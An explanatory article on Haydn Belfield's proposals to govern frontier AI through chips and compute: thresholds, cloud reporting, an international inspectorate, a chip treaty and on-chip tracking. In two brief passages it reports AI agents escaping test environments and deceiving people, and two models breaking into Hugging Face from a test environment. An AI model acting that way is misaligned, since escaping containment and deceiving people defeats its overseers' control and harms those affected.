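# Haydn Belfield's proposals for governing AI through chips and computing power

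## Who Haydn Belfield is and why he starts from chips

Haydn Belfield is a researcher on AI and international security who has worked at two University of Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Since 2022 he has written about governing the most advanced AI through the specialised chips it runs on and the data centres that hold thousands of them, an approach usually called compute governance. Belfield has proposed legal duties for companies that use more than a set amount of computing power, and an international agency to check that states enforce those duties. He has also proposed a treaty under which only states that meet the agency's standards could buy AI chips in quantity, and a programme of public computing for Britain and its allies.

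"Compute" here means the computing power used to train or run an AI system. A model learns from data during training. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Researchers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations, known as FLOPs (floating-point operations), and the totals for large models have more than twenty digits. An AI chip is a state-of-the-art data-centre processor for training and running such models. The term excludes the chips in phones, laptops and gaming cards, although these are capable too.

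### Career and writings

Haydn Belfield became a research associate and academic project manager at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in January 2017, according to the University of Oxford's profile page, *Haydn Belfield*. Before that, he was senior parliamentary researcher to a Labour member of the shadow cabinet, and the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based ways of doing good. His doctoral project at Oxford, "Bombs, Bugs, Bytes and Bots", examines why arms control has worked better for some weapons than for others, and what the nuclear, biological and cyber cases imply for AI. That background shows in his proposals, most of which borrow their design from nuclear institutions. The University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield* page lists him as a research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre. Neither profile is dated, so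 the affiliations on his papers are a safer guide, and both of his main papers on compute list the Leverhulme Centre.

His writing on compute grew out of competition law. He published a law-review article on AI and antitrust with Shin-Shin Hua in 2021, and they followed it in August 2022 with *Compute and Antitrust*, on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog. *Great British Cloud and BritGPT*, a briefing on British public computing, came out in May 2023. In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the general case for governing AI through compute, with Belfield as one of its three corresponding authors. His fullest statement is a paper he wrote alone, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which describes four institutions that could be based on control of compute.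 The paper is dated September 2024 and treats GPT-5 as a future model, but he did not post it until July 2025.

Belfield wrote one of the two 2024 papers alone and the other with Sastry and seventeen others. Five of the nineteen co-authors were then at OpenAI. The co-authors state that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, and that they differ a good deal over which of their example policies, if any, would be desirable. It is fair to attribute the paper's broad argument to Belfield, but not each mechanism in it. Even in his solo paper, he presents the institutions as scenarios to explore, with drawbacks as well as advantages.

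### How a chip reaches a model developer

A chip starts as a design. NVIDIA held more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of chip for training AI, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected. Belfield and Hua had put NVIDIA's share of graphics processors in 2022 at 20 per cent, far behind Intel's 62 per cent, but their count evidently included the processors inside ordinary PCs. Many chip designers also license ready-made building blocks from the British firm Arm.

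Fabrication plants, or fabs, then use light to print the circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company in the world makes, ASML in the Netherlands. Belfield and Hua write in the Verfassungsblog article that if one of the mirrors in such a machine were the size of Germany, its worst flaw would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high. TSMC in Taiwan buys these machines and manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Intel was the only other firm that Belfield and Hua counted as able to make advanced chips. A new fab cost about $10 billion and took several years to build. In memory chips, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 93 per cent of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory.

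After assembly, testing and packaging, the chips go into data centres. Google, Meta and Amazon own enough of these to train on their own hardware, but most developers rent computing power from cloud providers. In 2022 Amazon Web Services had 32 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft Azure 21 and Google Cloud 8, while Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent dominated a largely separate Chinese market. All these shares date from 2020 to 2023.

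### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that this supply chain makes compute easier to govern than the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

Large amounts of compute can be detected because they are bulky. An AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of chips. One cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100s, which Amazon announced in 2023, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The building that houses a supercomputer can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a power supply. Finding the building is easier than learning what it is used for, because most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware and a satellite picture does not show which models are running inside.

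Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it, and two users cannot use the chip's full capacity at the same time. Data and algorithms stop being excludable once they are published, because they are so easy to copy. For example, the United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

The compute used in a training run can be calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the length of the run. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, and the paper assumes 30 per cent utilisation. At that rate, Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster would need about 195 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the United States introduced reporting duties in 2023. The paper puts the cost of renting this much compute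 at no less than $100 million, but its own inputs, with a chip at $5.60 an hour, give about $520 million. The lower figure fits a run the size of GPT-4's, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The higher cost strengthens the paper's point that no consumer, university laboratory or start-up works on this scale.

The fourth property is the concentration of the supply chain. The authors rate each input, and the finished model, as follows.

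| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but the row for trained models explains why they want governments to act early. A thief can copy a model, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, so regulators would struggle to find every place it runs. The authors therefore think rules on the use of AI are too weak for the gravest risks unless there are also rules on its development.

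Belfield uses the same facts to compare chips with nuclear goods. He notes that each of the sensitive goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Chips look easier to control by that measure, but Sastry and colleagues concede in an appendix on the analogy that they look harder to control by others. Chips give off no radiation that port detectors could pick up. There is also no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which lets anyone download the result of a vast training run.

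### What governments could do with it

Sastry and colleagues describe uses that fall under visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing what. Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours they bill to each customer, and a low enough total rules out a frontier training run, which uses more compute than almost any run before it. Internet traffic is another clue, because a cluster that serves users needs a constant connection, while a cluster that is training a model usually reads data stored on site. An inspector could learn something from billing records and traffic without seeing the customer's data or code.

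Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. The mildest example is public computing time for academics. A much stronger one is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then sell them on or lease time on them at a pace they judged safe. In the authors' example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months and might fill only half of each order if progress is faster than society can adapt. The authors also warn that a reserve would push up chip prices, that its stockpile would lose value as better chips appeared, and that a few officials would control the speed of an entire technical field.

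Regulators can enforce rules through cloud companies. A developer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results before its provider released the computing power, and the provider could cut off access later if it found a violation. Under the proposal, a regulator would decide whether to grant or cut off access and the company would only carry out the decision, because a company that earns money from granting access will tend to grant too much.

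Each of these powers is open to abuse, and the authors discuss the risks at length. Reports on cloud customers could expose private lives and trade secrets, and spies would target a regulator's store of them. Hackers could take control of remote off-switches. Greater central control over compute would give powerful firms more reason to capture the regulator, and the authors warn that governments could use it to entrench authoritarian rule. Their main remedy is to keep the scope narrow. They estimate that AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules confined to them would leave nearly all computing unaffected. That protection weakens if people learn to train strong models on linked gaming cards, which the authors thought infeasible at the time but not impossible in principle.

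### Competition law and the value of a bottleneck

Belfield and Hua had reached a similar view of compute in a different way, by asking how competition authorities could deal with market power in AI. In their Verfassungsblog article, they argue that compute is a better thing to regulate than data or talent. An authority can count chips more easily than it can compare the value of two datasets or research teams. Remedies are easier too. A court can order a firm to sell a data centre, whereas engineers transferred to a rival may resign, and forcing a company to share its data may conflict with privacy law.

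They see a role for all four main branches of competition law. Merger control covers one firm's purchase of another. On abuse of dominance, they cite the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Amazon Web Services, which they expected to examine whether Amazon tied its products together or rewarded customers for buying only from it. State aid law governs subsidies, and the EU had just adapted its rules so that governments could cover the funding gap for a new chip plant. Cartel law bears most directly on Belfield's later work. If chipmakers agree to build security features into AI chips, a badly drafted agreement could break the law by shutting out new entrants, even if its purpose is safety.

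Competition authorities generally want more suppliers, but a safety regulator who relies on bottlenecks is better off with few. The article does not discuss this conflict, which is plain when the article is read alongside the 2024 argument. Sastry and colleagues count concentration among the advantages of governing AI through compute. They mention in a footnote that competition authorities have been exploring ways to reduce it, but they do not work out what happens if the authorities succeed.

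How much this matters depends on the step in the chain. ASML's position rests on decades of engineering and billions in investment, so no ruling could create a second supplier soon. The cloud market could change faster, but regulators would still have few companies to inspect if there were six large providers instead of three. The remedy also matters, because a forced sale adds a firm, while an order to serve rivals on fair terms does not. The more troubling possibility is that safety rules protect the incumbents. A regulator that depends on a handful of companies has a reason to keep them few, and critics already object that licences for large-scale AI training would raise barriers to competition.

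### The premise behind the proposals

All of this depends on what Belfield calls his key assumption, that the most capable models will keep needing the most compute. He expects the largest models to keep following "scaling laws", the observed regularities by which performance improves as developers add compute and data. GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he cites a forecast that another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. Such a training run would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Only five to ten companies would then matter for international governance.

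He says his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws began to fail, electricity proved hard to concentrate in such huge data centres, algorithms improved significantly, or distributed training advanced. If scaling failed, the largest model would no longer be the obvious one to worry about. Distributed training splits one run across many smaller sites that are harder to spot, and a shortage of power in any one place would give developers a reason to try it.

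Better algorithms are the difficult case for governing AI through compute, because every year they reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Sastry and colleagues reply that although more people can build last year's model, the best new one still takes a giant data centre. That answer is sound if the danger lies in whatever is most capable at the time, but much weaker if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as competence at designing a pathogen. Falling compute requirements will eventually bring that level within reach of hardware that nobody monitors. They largely accept this, writing that control of compute may do more to determine when a dangerous capability spreads and who has it first than whether it spreads, and that governments would have to use the delay to build defences.

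## Compute thresholds, cloud reporting and an international inspectorate

The main tool in Belfield's plan for domestic law is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. The plan builds on the idea that if only a handful of companies can pay for a frontier training run, a government can require each of them to give notice before starting one.

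Belfield uses compute as a proxy for danger because a developer knows the size of a training run in advance. He grants that regulating models by their abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those abilities only after training, and sometimes only after release. By then a criminal may have stolen the model or someone may have used it to do serious harm. A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. The companies above it carry out a frontier run only once or twice a year, and compliance costs little compared with the run itself. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it continues to cover only a few systems.

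### Four phases of domestic regulation

Belfield starts from four duties that governments had begun to place on developers by 2024, and describes how each could become stricter.

In Phase 1, the developer would first give notice of a planned frontier training run. Later, the developer would also have to provide a risk assessment, and might write a safety case for it, as operators of nuclear power stations already do. A safety case is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. It would cover the abilities the developer expects, its security and its plans for testing, and outside assessors would comment on it. Eventually the developer might need a regulator's approval, as people do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

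Phase 2 concerns theft and sabotage. Developers would tell the government how they protect the training process and the model's weights, and would later have to meet binding standards. Belfield uses the research organisation RAND's security scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping hostile states requires the top levels. He wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, and that companies might need help from intelligence agencies to go much higher.

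Phase 3 deals with developers who give no notice. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive detailed but anonymous usage reports. Belfield also cites a technique in which auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The test doesn't reveal what the chip is working on, so a late answer is only a reason to look further. Inspectors might later visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the usage reports are accurate. Regulators would halt runs that broke the rules and could penalise both the developer and the data centre.

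Phase 4 covers release. Companies would first share their own safety tests, then open their models to independent testers, and finally need permission to release a high-risk model. A dissatisfied regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

Governments would enforce these measures by denying AI chips to companies that reject oversight, so that those companies could not accumulate enough for a frontier training run. Unlike a fine, this sanction takes effect before the harm, and it is severe while chips are scarce. It has much less force against a company that already owns the chips for its next run.

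### Two training runs under the scheme

Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s would take about 390 days, so the developer uses 100,000 chips and expects to finish in 78 days. It notifies the regulator, submits a safety case and, in the mature version of the scheme, waits for approval. It trains the model in a secure data centre that auditors can check. Evaluators test the model during and after training, and the regulator decides whether the developer may release it.

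Another developer plans a run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the size of GPT-4's, which the 20,000-chip cluster would finish in four days. This developer gives no notice and writes no safety case. But in Belfield's diagram, the smaller model still goes through tests before release and oversight afterwards. That protects against a small but dangerous model. It also fits poorly with his promise of a light burden, because regulators who tested every model below the threshold would handle far more than a few a year.

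Belfield describes national thresholds as clustering around 10<sup>26</sup>, but the EU AI Act's is ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup>. Each run in the example falls on the same side of both thresholds, but GPT-4, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is above the European one and well below the other. Treaty proposals vary more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several that would ban training at levels ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>. The strictest would forbid even the smaller run in the example.

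### What cloud companies would report

All these thresholds depend on developers calculating their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies could provide one under a know-your-customer rule, which would require them to check and record who rents large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify their account holders. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, traces the idea to researchers who wanted cloud companies to keep records, verify what customers told them and help enforce the rules.

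A provider would record the customer's identity, the number of chips and the length of the job. The larger run in the example would come to about 190 million chip-hours, or about $1 billion at the earlier estimate of $5.60 per chip-hour. The smaller run would come to 1.9 million chip-hours and $10 million. The provider could not tell from these records what the model was for, or even whether the customer was training a model or running one for millions of users.

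If a customer rents computing power from several cloud companies, each company sees only part of the total, so a regulator would have to add up the reports. The rule also doesn't cover companies that train on their own hardware, which is why Belfield wants reports on large data centres too. Sastry and colleagues discuss reports from developers as well as cloud companies, and a regulator could compare the two sets of reports.

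The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the rule's provisions on AI training.

### The International AI Agency

National rules reassure a government only about its own companies. Belfield therefore proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has set nuclear safeguards and inspected nuclear sites since 1957. The new agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI, monitor compliance with them, and promote research and the sharing of benefits, which could include helping poorer countries with skills and computing. This last task comes from the IAEA's founding statute, under which the agency must spread peaceful nuclear technology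 as well as prevent its military use. It would also give states without frontier developers a reason to join.

The agency would grow out of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Belfield describes five phases:

1. The institutes test the GPT-5 generation of models during 2025.
2. They build a network for sharing data and methods. If they agree on the steps of a test and each government adopts them, they have in effect written an international standard.
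3. Governments use the regular AI summits to agree on safeguards, including what level of risk is too high.
4. Monitoring begins, at first with simple checks that companies have published what they promised, and later with remote cryptographic checks.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps only to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features on randomly chosen chips.

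Belfield expects an international inspectorate to develop slowly. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states took until the early 1970s to agree on its model for inspections. He also expects resistance, because American drug companies helped defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s by arguing that inspections would expose their trade secrets.

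A rival design, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would certify whole countries, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Belfield's agency would inspect individual companies and data centres. This approach demands more of member countries but makes false declarations harder to sustain.

Belfield thinks the agency will probably begin without China. He cites the general hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese anger at American chip export controls, and Western fear of espionage. Allies could use those export controls to encourage other states to join. China's absence would be a considerable drawback. Belfield writes that democracies should not be held back by safeguards that others ignore, but the agency could not tell them whether Chinese developers were ignoring safeguards.

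He answers three objections to the nuclear analogy. Some critics argue that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the main states already see frontier AI as a possible security threat, and that testing will produce the evidence to settle the question. Testing has not yet settled it. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and deceived people, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. The United States and China were not among them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).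 Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU is still seeking an agreement against American resistance, and that Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Belfield's reply is right about many governments but not about the United States and China, which matter most.

Other critics say that AI is intangible software, which inspectors cannot count like uranium. Belfield answers that this is true of the finished model but not of the training run, which needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. This is his best reply, although it does not help inspectors once someone has copied the model.

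The remaining objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield responds that most assessments judge it a success, and that 178 states belong to it. The agency has a good record of detecting violations but a weaker record of stopping them. Its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in 1992, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency might have only a few months to act while a model is being trained, so it would need a sanction ready in advance, which in Belfield's proposal is the chip treaty.

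Governments have meanwhile taken smaller steps in the direction he proposes. According to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November 2026 to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. These pledges resemble his second and third phases. No international body yet has the power to inspect a data centre.

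### Does training compute still track capability?

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters that somebody monitors and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Recent evidence casts doubt on both conditions.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. These are prices for running a model, whereas thresholds count the compute used to train one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that prices also fall because of better hardware,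 commercial pricing, and techniques such as distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. It cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed to train a model to a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year.

The two runs in the example differ by a factor of 100. At 2.7-fold a year, a developer could match the larger model with the smaller amount of compute after about four and a half years, though the uncertainty in that rate allows anything from two and a half years to eight. At 13-fold a year, it would take less than two years. A government that set a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore have several years' warning of a particular capability, but no permanent control over it.

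Small developers may not get all of that saving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to balancing model size and data better. Both changes help more at larger scale. If that still holds, compute requirements fall fastest for developers with the most compute. But small developers can build on large developers' work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

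Compute used after the main training run is a more direct problem. Since September 2024 developers have released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general index of capability has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older type. It cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that several things changed at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more compute for each answer. A threshold on total training compute can include reinforcement learning, but no current threshold counts inference, the compute used to produce answers. Ansari suggests that a capability which would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that makes many attempts.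 The numbers are illustrative, but the difference would move a model across Belfield's threshold.

Distributed training could undermine the other condition, that a frontier run needs a large and visible site. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that it could let developers exceed some thresholds without a large data centre, though the cost rises steeply with scale. He recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and registering smaller clusters.

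There is still a good case for thresholds, because regulators have no other way to know where to look before a model exists. Frontier companies also still need vast amounts of compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that pays for serving customers, but no small company could match it. Even Ansari, who thinks training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, would keep thresholds as a first screen and add rules for models in use.

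The evidence undermines the idea that one compute threshold can identify both the most advanced models and the dangerous ones. Governments must raise the threshold to follow the frontier, as Belfield intends, but lower it to keep catching models at a fixed level of danger as training becomes more efficient. His scheme is defensible if governments use the threshold to decide who must give notice before training, and tests of the finished model to decide what anyone may release. Testing models below the threshold, which he mentions only briefly, then becomes one of the scheme's most important parts.

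### The rules in force in late 2026

Belfield wrote that frontier regulation was already government policy in the United States, the EU, China and Britain, though the American policy did not last.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Main duties | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training runs, security and risk management to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
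| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Publish safety information, report incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk | State law, with penalties of up to $1 million |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 |

The European law comes closest to his scheme. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover since 2 August 2026. This gives the Commission much of the power that Belfield describes in Phase 4, but neither the EU nor California requires approval before training. The Commission also has few people for this work, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when the powers took effect, according to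 Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as quoted by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

At federal level, the United States now relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six technology companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. The agreement puts into practice the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes in *What's In A Name?*. Belfield also proposes outside auditors, but he would have governments deny chips to a company that refused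 them.

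## Export controls, a chip treaty and controls built into chips

In Belfield's domestic scheme, a government denies AI chips to a company that rejects oversight. He would apply the same sanction to countries through a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Members would sell AI chips in large quantities only to states that the International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards.

The treaty would build on existing export controls, laws that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Belfield calls this the start of a non-proliferation regime in all but name. The United States began largely alone, but the controls depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, where much of the chip supply chain is located. He thinks these governments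 cooperate because they share American worries about China and want to stay close to the United States.

### What a state must do to buy chips

Belfield's model for a chip treaty is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article III of that treaty strengthened the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had been founded eleven years earlier. It allows members to export nuclear material and processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under the agency's safeguards.

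Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a state that wanted AI chips would have to regulate frontier training in line with the AI agency's safeguards and track the chips on its territory. If the agency found that the state did not comply, members would stop selling it AI chips until it did. Members would also promise not to use their own chips for excessively risky training runs. Only a few governments would have to join at first, because the companies that matter are in the United States and the four other countries named above. The agreement would cover only AI chips, which are one in 400,000 chips, so trade in ordinary electronics would not change.

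Belfield expects governments that regulate AI to want a chip treaty for their own protection. Otherwise another state could set itself up as a "compute haven", like a tax haven, where developers train models without oversight. Countries that regulate AI would lose business to it and still face the danger from its models.

The sanction works only if states cannot stockpile chips in advance. Belfield argues that they can't, because new generations arrive so quickly that old chips fall behind within years or even months. This argument holds for a developer competing at the frontier, but less well for a state that wants one particular dangerous capability. If better algorithms keep bringing the 2.7-fold yearly gain mentioned earlier, then in three years a stockpile could train a model that would take about twenty times as many chips to train today.

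He concedes that the agreement could look as unfair as the nuclear treaty, which divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. He expects complaints from large chip importers without frontier regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He replies that any state can qualify by adopting the safeguards. But Belfield wrote before the United States revoked Executive Order 14110 and turned to voluntary commitments. The United States is the most important exporter, and it would now probably fail the test it would apply to its customers, which makes the charge of unfairness much harder to answer.

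### A registry and a paper trail

The first two of Belfield's four phases need no new hardware. In Phase 1, each AI chip would receive a unique identity, and a registry would track it from manufacture to destruction. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Reports from NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with. Governments would also share limited information about large data centres and cloud jobs.

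Phase 2 would add a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be accountable, which would give every company in the chain a reason to check its buyers. Auditors would visit sites at random and compare the chips with the registry.

Belfield says auditors do not need to check every chip, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a data centre has registered 20,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are missing. An auditor who checks 300 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 5 per cent are missing, 60 checks are enough for the same chance.

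This works only if the operator has no time to prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes this point about an American bill that would require exported AI chips to have some way of revealing diversion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as one option. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that an operator with notice of a visit can move evidence before the inspectors arrive. She says nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at random or at short notice.

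### Finding a chip by the speed of its reply

In Phase 3, Agreement states could also require security features inside the latest AI chips, because they make all of them. The best-developed idea for tracking chips is location verification, in which a server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. An owner could extend that limit to about 750 km by replacing the fibre with a radio link, which is faster. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a congested network or an indirect cable route also causes delay. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but it can't show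 where a missing chip has gone. Inspectors would need servers close to the approved data centres and a rule for dealing with chips whose replies are repeatedly late.

Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would respond "a few microseconds" late, but the delay would be more than ten thousand times longer. If the chip is 8,000 km further away, the signal travels an extra 16,000 km there and back, which takes about 80 milliseconds. A delay of a few microseconds would mean the chip had moved only a few hundred metres. The mistake does not weaken his argument, since a delay of 80 milliseconds is far easier to measure. The method should also work over shorter distances. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore over fibre.

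Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from a different device near the server, so Belfield also wants tamper-resistant security modules. A more basic limit is that the test does not identify the chip's user, so a chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company rents it over the internet.

Engineers have already tried the method on NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, expects it to identify the country a chip is in. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom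 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as saying that location verification by software is "technically feasible to develop". The trade associations want proof that the method works worldwide before any law requires it, but the fund points out that they also oppose the deployment that would provide this proof.

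### Other features inside the chip

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine and from its owner, which makes a model harder to steal. It can also support remote attestation, in which the chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. An inspector could use this to confirm that a data centre was running approved software, but not to judge whether the resulting model was dangerous.

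Networking limits cap the speed at which chips exchange data. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, so chips with a low cap are hard to combine into a large cluster. The cap makes a diverted chip less useful, though it doesn't help anyone locate it. Belfield suggests members could sell capped chips to countries they would not trust with normal ones. Training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken this control.

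Under multiparty control, a large training run starts only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures, so each has a veto. The value of their approval depends on how much they know about the run, and a government that held a key could also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

Remote enforcement is the most drastic feature. A small co-processor on the chip needs a certificate that an outside party regularly renews, and without a valid certificate the chip slows down or stops. If a shipment disappeared, the authorities could switch off its chips, but they would first have to know it was missing, which again depends on the registry and location checks.

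None of these features counts how much training a chip has done, although compute thresholds would benefit most from such a count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility, describes proposals for on-chip meters. In one, 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip would each use up an allowance as the chip worked. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add about half a per cent to an H100's transistor count. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and they would be a weak defence against an owner who wanted to cheat.

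The same paper finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters and built-in enforcement, are the furthest from ready. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Work that started in 2026 would take effect between about 2031 and 2034. Belfield puts these mechanisms in his third phase for this reason. The paper recommends aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can resist every attack by a state. Lennart Heim, Belfield's co-author on the 2024 compute paper, has also called for less enthusiasm about hardware mechanisms.

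### Backdoors and the buyers' trust

A chip that a foreign government can locate or disable is a risk to its owner, even if the government's purpose is safety. Hackers could exploit the controls, and customers have to trust that Washington would not use them in a trade dispute.

American legislators have taken this fear seriously. Foster originally wanted rules that would keep unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, analyses a draft bill that bans features that weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. The bill leaves throttling and the collection of usage data to a later study. Belfield's location checks fit within those limits, but the automatic remote enforcement he describes probably does not.

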